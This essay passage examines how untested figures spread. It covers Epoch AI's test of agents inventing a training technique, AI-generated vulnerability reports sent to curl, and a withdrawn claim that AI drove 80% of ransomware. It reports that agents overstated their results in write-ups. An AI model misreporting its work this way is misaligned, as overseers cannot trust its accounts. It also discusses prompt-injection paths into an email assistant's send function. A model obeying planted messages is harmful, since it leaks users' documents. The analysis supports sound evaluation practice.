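AI agents now run experiments and write up the results, so an untested figure can lose that label before any person has seen it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found this when it tested whether agents can invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which leading models had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had not seen. The researchers' technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

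The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the agents overstated what they had achieved in their write-ups.

This case shows that leading models can exaggerate on serious work, but it covers only one task and two models, so it doesn't show how often agents do so. Epoch AI was unusually well placed to notice because it knew how much improvement a good technique should produce. Someone who asks an agent to measure how often attacks on the email assistant succeed has no such figure for comparison, and has to rely on saved outputs and recheck the judge's verdicts.

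One possible cause is that agents misjudge how good their results are and so describe them too strongly. In another experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers behind the original papers rejected both results. One recurring failure was poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish, though the experiment did not test whether agents exaggerate their results.

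Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom Clark quotes in the newsletter *Import AI*, consider "a confident wrong number" worse than honest uncertainty, because nobody who uses the number later can tell that it is wrong. This is also true when a person produces the number, but an agent can produce a hundred write-ups in the time a person needs for one.

### Vulnerability reports that nobody reproduced

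Maintainers of open-source software encountered the problem early, in reports of security flaws. Such a report can name a function, describe an attack and assign a severity even if nobody has triggered the flaw. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data. In his 2025 blog post *Death by a thousand slops*, he wrote that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all the reports had described real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours.

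Stenberg's team began asking everyone who reported a flaw whether they had used AI. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to check that they understood the problem, and the team banned people who sent worthless reports. At the end of January 2026, curl also stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive.

The outside reviews of Anthropic's findings suggest that AI has since become much better at this work. The use of AI was only ever an indirect sign that a report was false, and it is no longer a good one. The most useful proof is an input that makes the program fail on the maintainer's own computer, because the maintainer can then check the claim without trusting whoever sent it. A report of an attack on the email assistant can offer the same kind of proof by including the planted message, the assistant's version and the resulting email.

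### Whether to publish early warnings

An analyst may see from a diagram that a stranger's email can reach the assistant's send function. The simplest rule, to publish nothing until somebody has tested it, would have stopped the 80% claim, but it would also stop the analyst from reporting this path. Tests take time, and some are too dangerous to run in full. Attackers can use the path in the meantime, even if nobody has put a percentage on it.

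Later reports lend some support to the direction of the 2025 warning. ZeroFox, a security company, describes a ransomware attack run by an AI agent, which another company, Sysdig, disclosed in July 2026. Black Kite's *Ransomware Groups Are Vibe-Coding Their Way Past Old Defenses* (2026) concludes that AI has made a narrow set of ransomware tasks much cheaper. ZeroFox and Black Kite sell security products, so they have some commercial interest in the threat being seen as serious. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, is more sceptical, arguing in *Beyond the Hype* that AI is not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime. Even if the more worried view is right, it doesn't support the 80% figure, because attacks in 2026 can't show what share of attacks used AI in 2024.

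A company that believed the 80% figure might have bought defences against AI threats and neglected more ordinary ones. Beaumont argued that real incidents pointed to stolen passwords and accounts without multi-factor authentication. Gooding notes that Verizon's 2025 data breach report also found that attackers mainly got in through stolen credentials and unpatched flaws. She also points out that the paper urged companies to embrace AI in managing cyber risk, and that Safe Security sells an AI-driven product for assessing that risk. Nobody seems to have measured the claim's effect on security spending, so this harm is plausible but unproven.

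Readers can also mistake concern about a threat for evidence of it. In a survey sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey measured concern, and some of those chiefs may have read that AI was behind 80% of attacks. Anyone who cites the survey to support the 80% figure could be counting the same claim twice.

For a system like the email assistant, false reassurance is probably a worse mistake than false alarm. A wrongly alarmed owner will run a test and discover the error, but one who mistakes an untested 6% for a measured rate, and considers 6% acceptable, may never test the system.

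Lost trust is harder to see but may last longer. Hutchins wrote that he burst out laughing at the paper's title. The next group to warn about AI and ransomware will meet some of the same ridicule, even if it has examined every attack.

#### When a warning needs a number

Often the owner can act without a precise figure. Suppose the owner expects one serious attempt to steal a document, a leak would cost $100,000, and asking users to approve each outgoing email would stop the attack at a cost of $500. Asking for approval is worth it if the attack's chance of success is above $500 / $100,000, or 0.5%. The analyst's wider range for the email assistant, 0.6% to 30%, is entirely above that, so the warning is enough for the owner to decide without the 6% figure.

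If the only available fix cost $10,000, the threshold would be 10%, which is inside the range. The owner couldn't decide from the estimate alone and would need a test. In both cases the analyst can warn the owner immediately, but if the warning gave only a single unlabelled percentage, the owner couldn't tell which case applied.

Researchers can therefore warn of an attack early if they describe its path, say in the same sentence that nobody has tested it, and explain what test would settle the matter. A number belongs in the warning only if the reasoning supports one and a decision depends on it. Murray and colleagues' estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime, which also cover ransomware, come close to meeting this standard. They are no more tested than the 80% figure, but the researchers said so and published the steps in their reasoning, so critics can dispute a step without anyone having to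 withdraw the paper.

Sysdig handled a smaller inference well. The ransom note in its case gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation. A language model could have reproduced the address from its training data, or the attacker could have chosen it deliberately. According to ZeroFox, Sysdig suggested both explanations and did not choose between them, even though the first is more newsworthy.

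Siegel and colleagues could have done the same with their data. Their summary might have read: "In 2024 we recorded 2,811 attacks by ten groups. Eight of those groups, which we believe use AI, carried out 2,272 of the attacks. We did not check whether AI played a part in any of them." They could then have made all three points that Siegel later called the main ones. Some people would see a drawback in this wording, since a careful sentence gets less attention than an alarming number. But the attention the paper got lasted only until specialists read it, and much of it then went to the mistake.

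Whoever publishes a figure also has to correct the copies they control. MIT Sloan corrected the article on its website, but the summary of its May 2025 conference still gives the 80% figure, with no note about the withdrawal.
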